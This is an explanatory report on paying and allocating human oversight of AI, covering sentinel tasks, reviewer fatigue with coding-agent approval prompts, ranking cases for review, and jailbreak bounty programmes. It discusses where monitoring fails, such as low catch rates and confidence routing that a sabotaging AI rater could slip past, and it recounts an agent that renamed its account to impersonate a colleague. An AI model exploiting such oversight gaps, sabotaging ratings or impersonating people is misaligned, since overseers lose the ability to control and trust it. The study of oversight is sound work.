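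The safest sentinels are real AI mistakes that people have already corrected, since these look exactly like the errors that matter. An AI that is almost always right produces few of them. At *p* = 0.0001, a firm that reviews 100,000 tasks a day needs 5,000 sentinels a day, but the AI makes only ten real errors a day. Reviewers who put in half effort catch five of those, or about 1,800 a year, which is fewer than the firm needs for a single day. The firm would have to reuse caught errors or make new sentinels by altering correct answers.

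Reviewers can sometimes tell that an answer has been altered. If the answer is a number, a small change may fall within the margin that a careful reviewer would accept, and a large one may be obvious. Yin and colleagues argue that this problem matters less in work like proofreading, where most of the effort goes into finding mistakes rather than fixing them. A planted mistake can then be easier to fix than a real one, as long as finding it takes the same careful reading.

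*Somebody also has to know the right answer.* This is easy for a typo but hard for a conversation with a person who may be suicidal. Even OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about such conversations, so a bonus there rewards reviewers for agreeing with whoever wrote the answer key.

A firm can't plant a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. The model treats effort as equally effective at finding every error, but planting Ts helped students much less with finding Os. Reviewers could similarly become very good at finding the errors their employer plants without getting much better at finding others. Prizes for finding new kinds of failure reward people for looking beyond the planted errors.

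The model also leaves out false alarms, because its reviewers never change a correct answer to a wrong one. Real reviewers might do so often if they earn a bonus for correcting sentinels and lose nothing for changing correct answers. In the worked example with the AI agent, false alarms were the main cost of reviewing very rare harms. A firm would therefore need to include known-answer items on which the AI is right, and deduct pay when a reviewer overrules the AI on one of them.

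### How people respond to pay

In the simple model, effort rises in proportion to the reward, but real workers are less predictable. Mason and Watts found in 2009 that crowdworkers who were paid more per task did more tasks but didn't do them better. The workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than the others.

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues found that pay can improve quality in some kinds of work. They asked 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to proofread articles containing 20 planted typos for a base payment of $0.50. Some workers could earn another $1 if they found at least 75% of the typos that others found. They caught 1.3 more typos on average than workers with no bonus.

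Workers who got the extra $1 unconditionally also found 1.3 more typos. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers fear a requester will refuse to pay for poor work, so they see even a flat payment as depending partly on quality. When the researchers guaranteed the base payment to anyone who found a single typo, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer. Mason and Watts may have seen no improvement because their instructions had already made clear what was expected.

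Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses work only when extra effort produces better work. A buyer can check in advance whether people who spend longer on a task do it better. The size of the bonus may matter less, provided it is big enough to notice. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that size alone affected neither quality nor effort, but changing the bonus between tasks affected both.

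The proofreading experiment resembles a sentinel scheme because workers were looking for planted errors. The chance to triple their pay led people to find only 1.3 more typos out of 20, even though no AI was telling them that the text was fine.

Paying people for accuracy can make them follow an AI more. In *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues had almost 1,500 people estimate prices with help from an algorithm. Those paid for accuracy relied on it more than those on fixed pay. This is sensible if the algorithm is better than the person, but it also leaves fewer people checking the algorithm.

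*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) shows why a rational person may follow an AI even when their own judgement is better. If a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one carries no penalty, and the effort of solving the task is equivalent to losing 1 penny, a person should accept the AI's answer unless their own is at least 17 percentage points more likely to be right.

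To counter this, they tried paying extra for independent work. They had 180 people classify distorted images, either by accepting an AI's answer or by working it out themselves. One group earned 6 pence for any correct answer. The other two earned 3 pence, plus a bonus for correct answers they worked out themselves. One of these groups could earn a 3-pence bonus on every image, and the other a 6-pence bonus only on images where the AI was unsure.

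| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The bonus on every image made people look much more independent, but many were copying the AI's answer to collect the money, and accuracy fell slightly. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points on the images where human judgement was most useful, but by only one point overall. People offered the targeted bonus also found the work more demanding and finished fewer images than those with no bonus.

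A sentinel bonus is harder than a targeted bonus to collect by copying the AI's answer, because that answer is wrong on every task that pays the sentinel bonus. The targeted bonus also depends on accurate estimates of the AI's uncertainty, so it can't direct reviewers' attention to mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. Sentinel tasks can imitate those mistakes.

Money only partly offsets people's tendency to accept an AI's answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about obscure visual details in films and let some of them consult an AI that was nearly always wrong. In the third of their five experiments, people without AI got 28% of the questions right, while people who could consult it got 10% right but were far more confident. When a correct answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 10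 cents, people with AI got 17% right. They asked for advice slightly less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, but almost never said "I don't know". The participants didn't know how bad the AI was, whereas Yin and colleagues assume that reviewers know the AI's error rate.

One experiment directly supports the paradox's prediction that people check less when the AI is better. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters each assessed 44 job applications. Recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

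Review can also fail when reviewers are attentive. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and others of hundreds of radiologists. The AI was better than about three-quarters of them, yet the radiologists who could use it did no better on average than those who couldn't. Those with the AI gave its predictions too little weight and overlooked that the predictions were often based on the same information they had. Paying them to check harder wouldn't have corrected either mistake.

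Choosing different reviewers may help more than raising their pay. In *Bias in the loop*, an annotation experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance, and people sceptical of AI caught more of its errors.

Reviewers also need the skill to recognise an error when they look. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models how people lose this skill when the AI does most of the work. To stay equally skilled, they must work through a share *γ / (φp + γ)* of cases themselves, where *φ* is how fast they learn from the AI's failures and *γ* is how fast their skill fades. Even if *φ* is ten times *γ*, that share is 91% at *p* = 0.01 and 99.9% at *p* = 0.0001. Sentinels might supply some of the missing practice. The simple model leaves out this loss of skill by assuming that full effort catches every error.

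A firm can also remove the temptation to copy by not showing reviewers the AI's answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with people checking facts in AI-written sentences. The AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of unaided people was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

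When the AI also gave these people its verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on it too much. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But as people got better with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate.

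## Dividing a fixed amount of human review among an AI agent's actions

Better pay and better evidence can make reviewers more careful, but someone still has to decide which cases they see. This question comes up constantly with coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before each of these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people keep clicking "approve" but no longer read the requests closely.

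An automated check can reduce the number of requests for human review. It scores the risk of each action, lets those below some threshold run, and *escalates* the rest (passes them to a person). Each review uses time and concentration that another case might need, so setting the threshold is a decision about how to allocate reviewers' attention. The right threshold for an action would depend only on that action if reviewers had unlimited time and never got tired.

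### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a small model of this problem. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand as safe, needing approval, or forbidden. Many were deliberately hard, such as a deletion command disguised by encoding, or an alarming command that only clears out downloaded packages. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases, and a language model scored the rest. Turan then assigned a cost to each outcome:

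| Correct label | Actions | Cost of letting it run | Cost of escalating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| Forbidden | 31 | 50 | 1 |

These penalties favour a very low threshold for escalation. If an action is either safe or forbidden, escalating it has the lower expected penalty once the chance that it is forbidden passes 2%. The policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything. But in the table, every review carries the same penalty, however many came before it, and the reviewer is always right.

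Turan therefore added a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews, then gets worse by two percentage points with each further review, down to a floor of 20%:

*reliability at review ℓ = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))*

With a capacity of 25, reliability falls to 50% at the 50th review and 20% at the 65th. The next table shows how many of the 83 dangerous actions (those not labelled safe) got through, either because the check let them run or because the tired reviewer approved them.

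| Reviewer capacity C | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

More review made the system less safe because harmless actions that arrived before a dangerous one tired the reviewer. Adding cases to the end of the queue can't let more dangerous actions through, since even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of them. A reviewer who saw the riskiest actions first could safely work through the whole list, but an agent's actions arrive one at a time, and the agent waits for each answer.

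The curve can also be used to calculate the cost of an extra review. Suppose the reviewer has done 30 reviews and 20 more are coming, each of which would prevent an expected loss of $100 if the reviewer were fresh. One extra review now lowers the catch rate on all 20 by two percentage points, which costs 20 × 0.02 × $100 = $40. If the extra review avoids a loss of only $30, it does more harm than good, even before counting the reviewer's pay.

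Turan acknowledges that this is a simulation, so the harm from over-escalation follows from the assumed curve and isn't evidence about real people. The idea of a tiring reviewer also has precedents, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) likewise lets accuracy fall with workload. Turan had a language model play three reviewer personas and label the actions, to see how far they agreed. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe.

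Two thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, so R was only 1.5, far from a real agent's conditions. The assumed reviewer accounts for most of the high share of danger let through (42%), which Turan blames on weak risk scores. With a capacity of 25, even a perfect check that escalated exactly the 83 dangerous actions would let about 37% through.

The best escalation policy also depends on the parameters of the fatigue curve. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) varied these in another assumed fatigue model, and the ranking of policies changed. Showing reviewers fewer prompts helped only if the remaining prompts were the ones that mattered.

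### How people handle approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most direct measurement of how often people refuse dangerous commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

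The decline fits Turan's assumption, although testers who got through more prompts may have been hastier. The starting level doesn't fit, because even when fresh, these testers caught a smaller share of dangerous actions than the 20% Turan assumes for an exhausted reviewer. Cutting the number of prompts would therefore help, but even the first few would get little scrutiny.

Another experiment suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, too few to tire them out. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank activity to help with a trip budget. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Let the Agent Do It?* that people explicitly approved most of these seven kinds of overreach.

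Outside experiments, Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate isn't necessarily a failure. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, which suggests they read plans more critically.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review.

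Reviewers may become less strict about agent-written code with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. Some of the extra trust may be deserved, but the drop in comments suggests reviewers were also looking less closely.

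Many users save their attention by turning approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent approve everything automatically. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. If a check learned its threshold from past approvals, the threshold would partly reflect users' fatigue.

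Anthropic chose to stop asking users about most actions. Its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

The same experiment shows that an ordinary reviewer would add little to this check. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a person reads everything that the check lets through. At those rates, the person would read about 175,000 commands to catch one more dangerous one, which would take 243 hours at five seconds a command.

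Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in this comparison. The testers were also not protecting their own code, and the 89% figure doesn't measure how often the check blocks harmless commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Ranking the cases

If a person can review only some cases, the cases have to be ranked. Ranking by *uncertainty* starts with the cases where the AI's prediction is closest to 50%. Ranking by *expected loss* multiplies the chance of harm by its severity. Ranking by *expected improvement*, which is the value of information from the review, also considers whether the person is likely to change the decision for the better. The figures in this example are illustrative and assume that the agent would otherwise act and that the reviewer never blocks a harmless action.

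| Proposed action | Chance of harm | Cost of harm | Harm the reviewer catches | Expected loss | Loss avoided by review | Minutes | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a scratch folder | 50% | $20 | 90% | $10 | $9 | 1 | $9 |
| Install an unfamiliar package | 1% | $50,000 | 2% | $500 | $10 | 10 | $1 |
| Delete an old database table | 0.5% | $50,000 | 80% | $250 | $200 | 20 | $10 |
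| Overwrite a shared branch of code | 2% | $2,000 | 75% | $40 | $30 | 1 | $30 |

Ranking the actions by uncertainty puts the scratch folder first, although only $20 is at stake. Ranking by expected loss puts the package first, but any malicious code in it is so well hidden that the reviewer would almost never find it. Ranking by expected improvement puts the database table first. If minutes are scarce, the shared branch should come first, because 20 reviews like it take as long as checking the table and avoid $600 of losses instead of $200.

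Shah and colleagues compared similar rules on their chest X-ray data, with enough radiologist time to review 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the images. Their own rule used past readings to predict what the radiologist would say about each image, then ranked the images by how much that reading was expected to improve the choice of action. The main alternative that took costs into account ranked images by how close the AI's prediction was to the threshold for changing the action, rather than by expected loss.

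The table shows the average gain over no review, in points per 100 images. A correct decision earns one point, or five if it avoids the error that counts more.

| Weighting of errors | Share reviewed | Uncertainty | Closeness to threshold | Expected improvement | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Equal | 20% | 14.4 | 14.4 | 16.4 | 7.6 |
| Equal | 50% | 28.0 | 28.0 | 33.3 | 20.2 |
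| Missed disease counts five times | 5% | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Missed disease counts five times | 20% | 14.9 | 18.9 | 19.1 | 10.9 |
| Missed disease counts five times | 50% | 29.6 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 26.6 |
| False positive counts five times | 5% to 50% | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1–0.2 |

When missed diseases and false positives counted equally, ranking images by expected improvement clearly performed best at all four budgets. When a missed disease counted five times as much, it did barely better than ranking by closeness to the threshold at small budgets and slightly worse at 50%. When a false positive counted five times as much, it had no systematic advantage, because the radiologists' readings seldom changed the best action. In that case, ranking by uncertainty gained nothing, even with half the images reviewed.

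The X-ray model was often wrong, so reviewers had a lot to fix. With equal weights, reviewing a random half of the images raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. Reviewing all of them would therefore raise it by about 40, so the model must have been wrong on at least two images in five. An agent that rarely does harm is probably closer to the last row of the table, where most reviews change nothing.

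A reviewer may need to check only part of a case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) divided the assessment of scientific papers into ten aspects. A language model assessed all ten, and the researchers added human assessments of only some. On about 3,400 conference papers, this method predicted the final scores about as well as full human review did, using 20 to 30% of the human information. Human assessments helped most on aspects that strongly affected the final score and that the AI's assessment left uncertain. For a coding agent, this might mean asking a person only whether the destination of an upload is public, instead of showing them the whole script.

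### Learning where review is useful

A developer usually doesn't know at the start which kinds of case need people most. The method of Ye, Lyu and Tao learns this while it spends the budget. It aims to give each task a number of human labels proportional to

*√(importance × variance left after using the AI's prediction / cost of a label)*

A task with four times as much remaining variance gets twice as many labels, and one whose labels cost four times as much gets half as many.

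The saving of up to 22.7% came from synthetic tests in which the tasks differed widely in difficulty. On a real survey of 68 questions, the method saved at most 4.5%. With fewer than about 1,650 labels in total, or 24 per question, an even split did better. Yes/no questions caused most of the problems. If the early answers to a question agreed, its estimated variance fell, and the method collected few further answers while the estimate was still poor.

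Rare cases would cause this mistake almost every time. If one in 1,000 actions of some type is harmful, there is a 98% chance that the first 24 reviewed will all be harmless. An adaptive method would then move its reviews to other types of action, even though those 24 reviews provide almost no information about the risk.

### Routing work between AI and human raters

Even when an AI is the better judge overall, people can improve the result if they judge the right cases. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment, Jain and colleagues ran the AI checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. They sent sentences with a confidence of 62% or less to people. This routing works if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy and people don't struggle with the same sentences as the AI.

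Routing only the 280 uncertain sentences to people would also cut rating time from about 420 hours for all 1,918 sentences to about 61 hours, at the experiment's speed and number of ratings per sentence. Human verdicts on those 280 produced about 30 more correct answers than the AI's, or about one more for every two hours of rating.

However, people never saw most of the AI's mistakes. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, but only about 111 of these were among the 280 sent to people, and it was more confident about the other 125. Jain and colleagues argue for keeping people involved partly because future AI raters might sabotage the rating process. Routing by confidence offers little protection against sabotage, since an AI rater that gave the same wrong verdict every time would count as confident.

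The best cut-off also changes over time. In a later round of the experiment, individual raters' accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. It makes sense to send people more cases as they improve and fewer as the AI improves.

Ranking actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, usually long before the failure was visible. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. A reviewer who saw only the message would have had little reason to object. Errors tend to enter early, and people seem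 to read plans more critically than prompts, so reviewing one plan may use attention better than reviewing dozens of commands.

### Loss avoided per minute

The rule that follows is to review the cases where a minute of human time avoids the greatest expected loss, and to keep a share of reviews for cases chosen at random:

*priority = (expected loss without review − expected loss with review) / minutes of review*

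If all the cases were available at once, the developer would work down the list until time ran out, and the priority of the last case reviewed would be the escalation threshold. When actions arrive one at a time, the developer can estimate this threshold from recent traffic, raising it on busy days and lowering it on quiet ones. If reviews tire people, the developer should also subtract the harm to later reviews, like the $40 in the earlier example.

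To apply the rule, a developer has to know how likely an action is to be harmful, how bad the harm would be, how much would be lost by wrongly stopping the action, and how long a review takes. The developer also needs the reviewer's rates of misses and false alarms for that kind of action at that point in the day. Review times are easy to measure, but weighing harms and losses involves judgement. Turan chose to treat missing a forbidden action as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would have moved the threshold.

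The catch rate is probably the easiest number to get badly wrong. It was 13.6% for the commands in Anthropic's experiment, so a developer who assumed that people catch everything would overstate the harm prevented by review more than sevenfold. Sentinel tasks can measure the catch rate for known kinds of error. Estimating the chance of harm requires records of what agents did, but only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues log or audit agent actions.

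As with ads, random reviews can catch harm that the ranking wrongly treats as unlikely, but they find rare cases slowly. A team that chooses 5% of its 200 daily reviews at random does ten random reviews a day. At Anthropic's rate of one irreversible step in 125, it would see one about every 12 days. A harmful action that makes up one in 10,000 steps would turn up about once every three years, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

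## Paying per failure found: bounties and hired testers

Random review can take years to find a rare harmful action, so developers also pay people to provoke failures. They can hire testers by the hour or offer a prize, usually called a *bounty*, for each failure found. The developer pays hourly testers even if they find nothing, but pays a bounty only when someone finds a failure.

### Contractors who searched by the hour

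*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, measured how long hired testers take to find a failure. The researchers used a language model to continue short stories by one sentence and a classifier to block sentences it rated as injurious. They treated any new injury to a character as a catastrophe. Contractors tried to write passages in which somebody got hurt but which the classifier would let through. The researchers trained the classifier on these passages and on another language model's paraphrases of them, then had the contractors search again, this time with an editing tool that suggested changes.

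Contractors clocked in and out, and the website clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity, so the researchers could calculate the working time per failure. They didn't know the hourly pay because they hired the labellers through another company. The costs below assume $20 an hour, as in the Pong example.

| Classifier | Editing tool | Minutes per failure (95% interval) | Cost per failure |
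|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | No | 20 (16–24) | $6.67 |
| Before this training | Yes | 13 (12–14) | $4.33 |
| After this training | No | 44 (31–67) | $14.67 |
| After this training | Yes | 26 (24–29) | $8.67 |

Random search would have cost far more. Before this training, about three in 100,000 of the sentences that passed the filter contained an injury. Someone reading them at ten seconds each would need about 93 hours to find one, at a cost of about $1,850.

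The price per failure found roughly doubled as the classifier improved, but the failure rate on ordinary stories didn't measurably change. It was about 3.0 per 100,000 before the training and 2.2 after, with wide error bars. A rising price therefore shows that a system resists a particular kind of search better, but is weak evidence that it fails less often in ordinary use.

The failures found later were also less severe, according to one researcher's blind ratings of ten examples per classifier. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, while the researchers found more severe ones with the same tool, so the price of finding a serious failure depends heavily on who is looking.

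Someone also has to check each submission. In the first round, labellers judged that only 46% of the training examples contractors submitted were injurious. In the final test, the figure was 84%.

### The prizes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws. When OpenAI opened a security bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

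OpenAI and Anthropic now offer prizes for finding a *universal jailbreak*, a safety failure that is fairly easy to define. It is a single method that gets a model past its safeguards across a range of forbidden requests. The companies usually test for one with a fixed list of questions about biological or chemical weapons.

In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a two-month test with the same top prize, in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on ten questions without finding a universal jailbreak. That version of the safeguards refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic revised it and opened the new version to the public for a week in February 2025.

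This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. The safeguards held for five days, and then four entrants got answers to all eight. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. It had promised $10,000 to the first entrant to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, but it paid all four entrants a total of $55,000.

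The top prize rose to $25,000 in the programme Anthropic announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). When it ended in May, the company moved its participants into an ongoing programme, also by invitation only.

In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) started a private programme that offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answers using several methods. It offered the same prizes in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize for the first universal jailbreak, now for five questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled that prize to $50,000 and made the programme ongoing, with smaller awards for partial success at its discretion. Searchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

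### Whether the prize covers the search

If finding a failure takes 1,000 hours on average and the searcher could earn $100 an hour elsewhere, the prize must exceed $100,000 to make the search worthwhile, even before compensating for risk. At that wage, OpenAI's $50,000 covers 500 hours.

Anthropic's public test came close to this example, with one winner for every 925 hours of searching. Winners received $13,750 on average, which works out to about $15 per hour searched by all participants. Paying $100 for each of those hours would have cost $370,000 in total. Some people evidently search for reasons other than money, since the test had been open for two days before Anthropic announced any cash prizes. A company can get a lot of cheap searching this way, but it may not get the same enthusiasm for every new model.

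The risk to each searcher is large. If a failure takes 1,000 hours to find on average, someone who can spare 200 hours has only an 18% chance of finding it. The other 82% of the time, they get nothing for the $20,000 of other earnings they gave up. Developers who hire testers take over this risk, and can bear it more easily because they pay for many searches.

The usual objection to hourly pay is that testers may stop looking hard. This is a bigger problem when failures are rarer. At 26 minutes per failure, a Redwood contractor would find about 18 in an eight-hour day, so anyone who stopped trying would soon stand out. If a failure takes 1,000 hours to find on average, even a diligent tester has a 90% chance of finding nothing in the first 100 hours. The developer can't tell from the results whether that tester was unlucky or idle, and a clock that detects inactivity can't show whether an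 active tester is thinking. Planted weaknesses could help, much as sentinel tasks do for reviewers.

When finds are very rare, prizes are most useful for motivating searchers but also expose them to the most risk. A developer could reduce that risk by paying $50 an hour plus $50,000 per find. A searcher who needs 1,000 hours per find on average would still expect to earn $100 an hour, and would have earned $10,000 after 200 unsuccessful hours.

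OpenAI's security bounty now gives regular searchers somewhat better terms, although it still pays them only when they find a flaw. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, describes a five-tier loyalty scheme and bonuses for high-quality reports. The base reward for a critical flaw in a core product is up to $30,000, or $100,000 for an exceptional one.

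### Duplicate finds and false reports

Anthropic's security bounty rewards only the first report of a flaw. This stops a company from paying repeatedly for the same information, but others who find the flaw go unpaid for their time.

Suppose a system has one serious flaw, and anyone who searches for 100 hours has a 20% chance of finding it. If time is worth $100 an hour, a lone searcher needs a prize of at least $50,000 to break even. If ten people search independently, there is an 89% chance that somebody finds the flaw, but each person has only a 9% chance of winning, so the prize has to reach about $112,000 to cover their time. If the developer instead hired the same ten people one after another and stopped at the first find, it would have the same 89% chance of success and spend about $45,000 on average, but the search could take ten times as long.

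Duplicate reports help estimate how many failures exist. If two testers each find ten failures and five are the same, each seems to have found about half of the total, which would be roughly 20. If none were the same, many more failures would probably remain. People who expect no reward for a duplicate have little reason to report it, so the developer may never learn how much testers' findings overlap.

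AI tools seem to be making duplicates more common. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, links Anthropic's shorter deadline, which takes effect in 2027, to the greater chance that others will find the same software flaw.

The same tools make it easy to write a plausible report, but the buyer still has to check each one. The code-hosting company GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). A bounty can therefore use a lot of expert time even if nobody wins the prize. If an expert spends half an hour on each of 2,000 worthless submissions, checking them takes 1,000 hours, as long as the search in the earlier example. Anthropic avoided much of this work in its public test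 by having a model grade the answers.

### What an unclaimed prize shows

Participants in Anthropic's first test searched for 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If every hour of searching was equally likely to succeed, the developer can be 95% confident that those participants would have needed more than about 1,000 hours on average to find one. This lower bound is useful, but a well-funded attacker could pay for 1,000 hours of work.

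The bound also applies only to people about as skilled and persistent as the 183 participants. They averaged about 16 hours each, and someone who works on a system for months may find weaknesses that nobody would find in that time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which describes its work with two government testing institutes, reports that sustained collaboration uncovered more complex vulnerabilities.

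A prize can also go unclaimed because it is too small to attract the best searchers, or because somebody found a jailbreak and kept it secret. Anyone who can sell a method for more than the prize, or wants to use it to do harm, has little reason to report it.

Developers can also offer a bounty for the wrong kind of failure. In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards with a public bounty that drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. SC World's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that participants found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on specific tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found none at all.

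Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it and a related model because Amazon researchers had reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, and Fable 5 stayed offline for almost three weeks.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the failure was minor because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and notes that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Even if Anthropic is right about the severity, the absence of a universal jailbreak gave little warning of a narrower failure that mattered a great deal to the government and customers.

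### Failures that are hard to demonstrate

Bounties favour failures that a searcher can reproduce on demand. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026, despite its earlier doubts. One category covers attacks in which someone else's text takes control of a user's AI agent. The attack must work at least half the time to qualify. An attack that works once in 10,000 attempts would not qualify, although someone who tried it on a million users would succeed about 100 times. For flaws outside the listed categories, OpenAI looks for a direct path to harm and a specific fix.

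The rewards also steer searchers towards conventional security flaws. Quinn, a journalist who covered the launch, reports a maximum reward of $7,500 for safety problems, compared with $100,000 for security flaws at the time.

OpenAI has good reason to ask for reproducible failures, because it can verify them easily and test whether a fix works. It could still pay more for severe failures than for easy ones. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which could be a basis for prizes. The scale considers how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it.

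A scale like this would discourage people from collecting trivial finds, but it wouldn't solve the problem for rare accidents. It gives higher scores to methods that are easy to discover and use, which makes sense when the danger is deliberate misuse. A severe mistake that an agent makes unpredictably, without anyone trying to cause it, would score poorly on both.

Hourly pay gives testers time to investigate a suspicion they can't yet demonstrate. But the developer still has to ask for the kind of failure it wants. Redwood's tool accepted any passage the classifier rated as safe enough and the contractor considered injurious, so contractors had no particular reason to look for worse injuries.

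### Findings that stay with one firm

OpenAI's non-disclosure terms for its 2025 prizes and its April 2026 prize cover all prompts, responses, findings and communications. If three firms have the same weakness and each needs a 1,000-hour search at $100 an hour to find it, they spend $300,000 in total. Sharing the findings from one search could have cut that to $100,000. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how thorough the search was.

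The main argument for secrecy is that publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers before the developer could fix it. That is a good reason not to publish the method, but firms could still share it with each other in confidence. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to notify government counterparts of significant jailbreaks, and it is developing its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

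The argument for withholding information is much weaker for hours, payouts and the number of participants. Anthropic published all three for its public test. Redwood went further and released every adversarial dataset from its project. This was easier because a sentence that gets past a story filter is of little use to an attacker.

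## The market for expert labellers in 2025 and 2026

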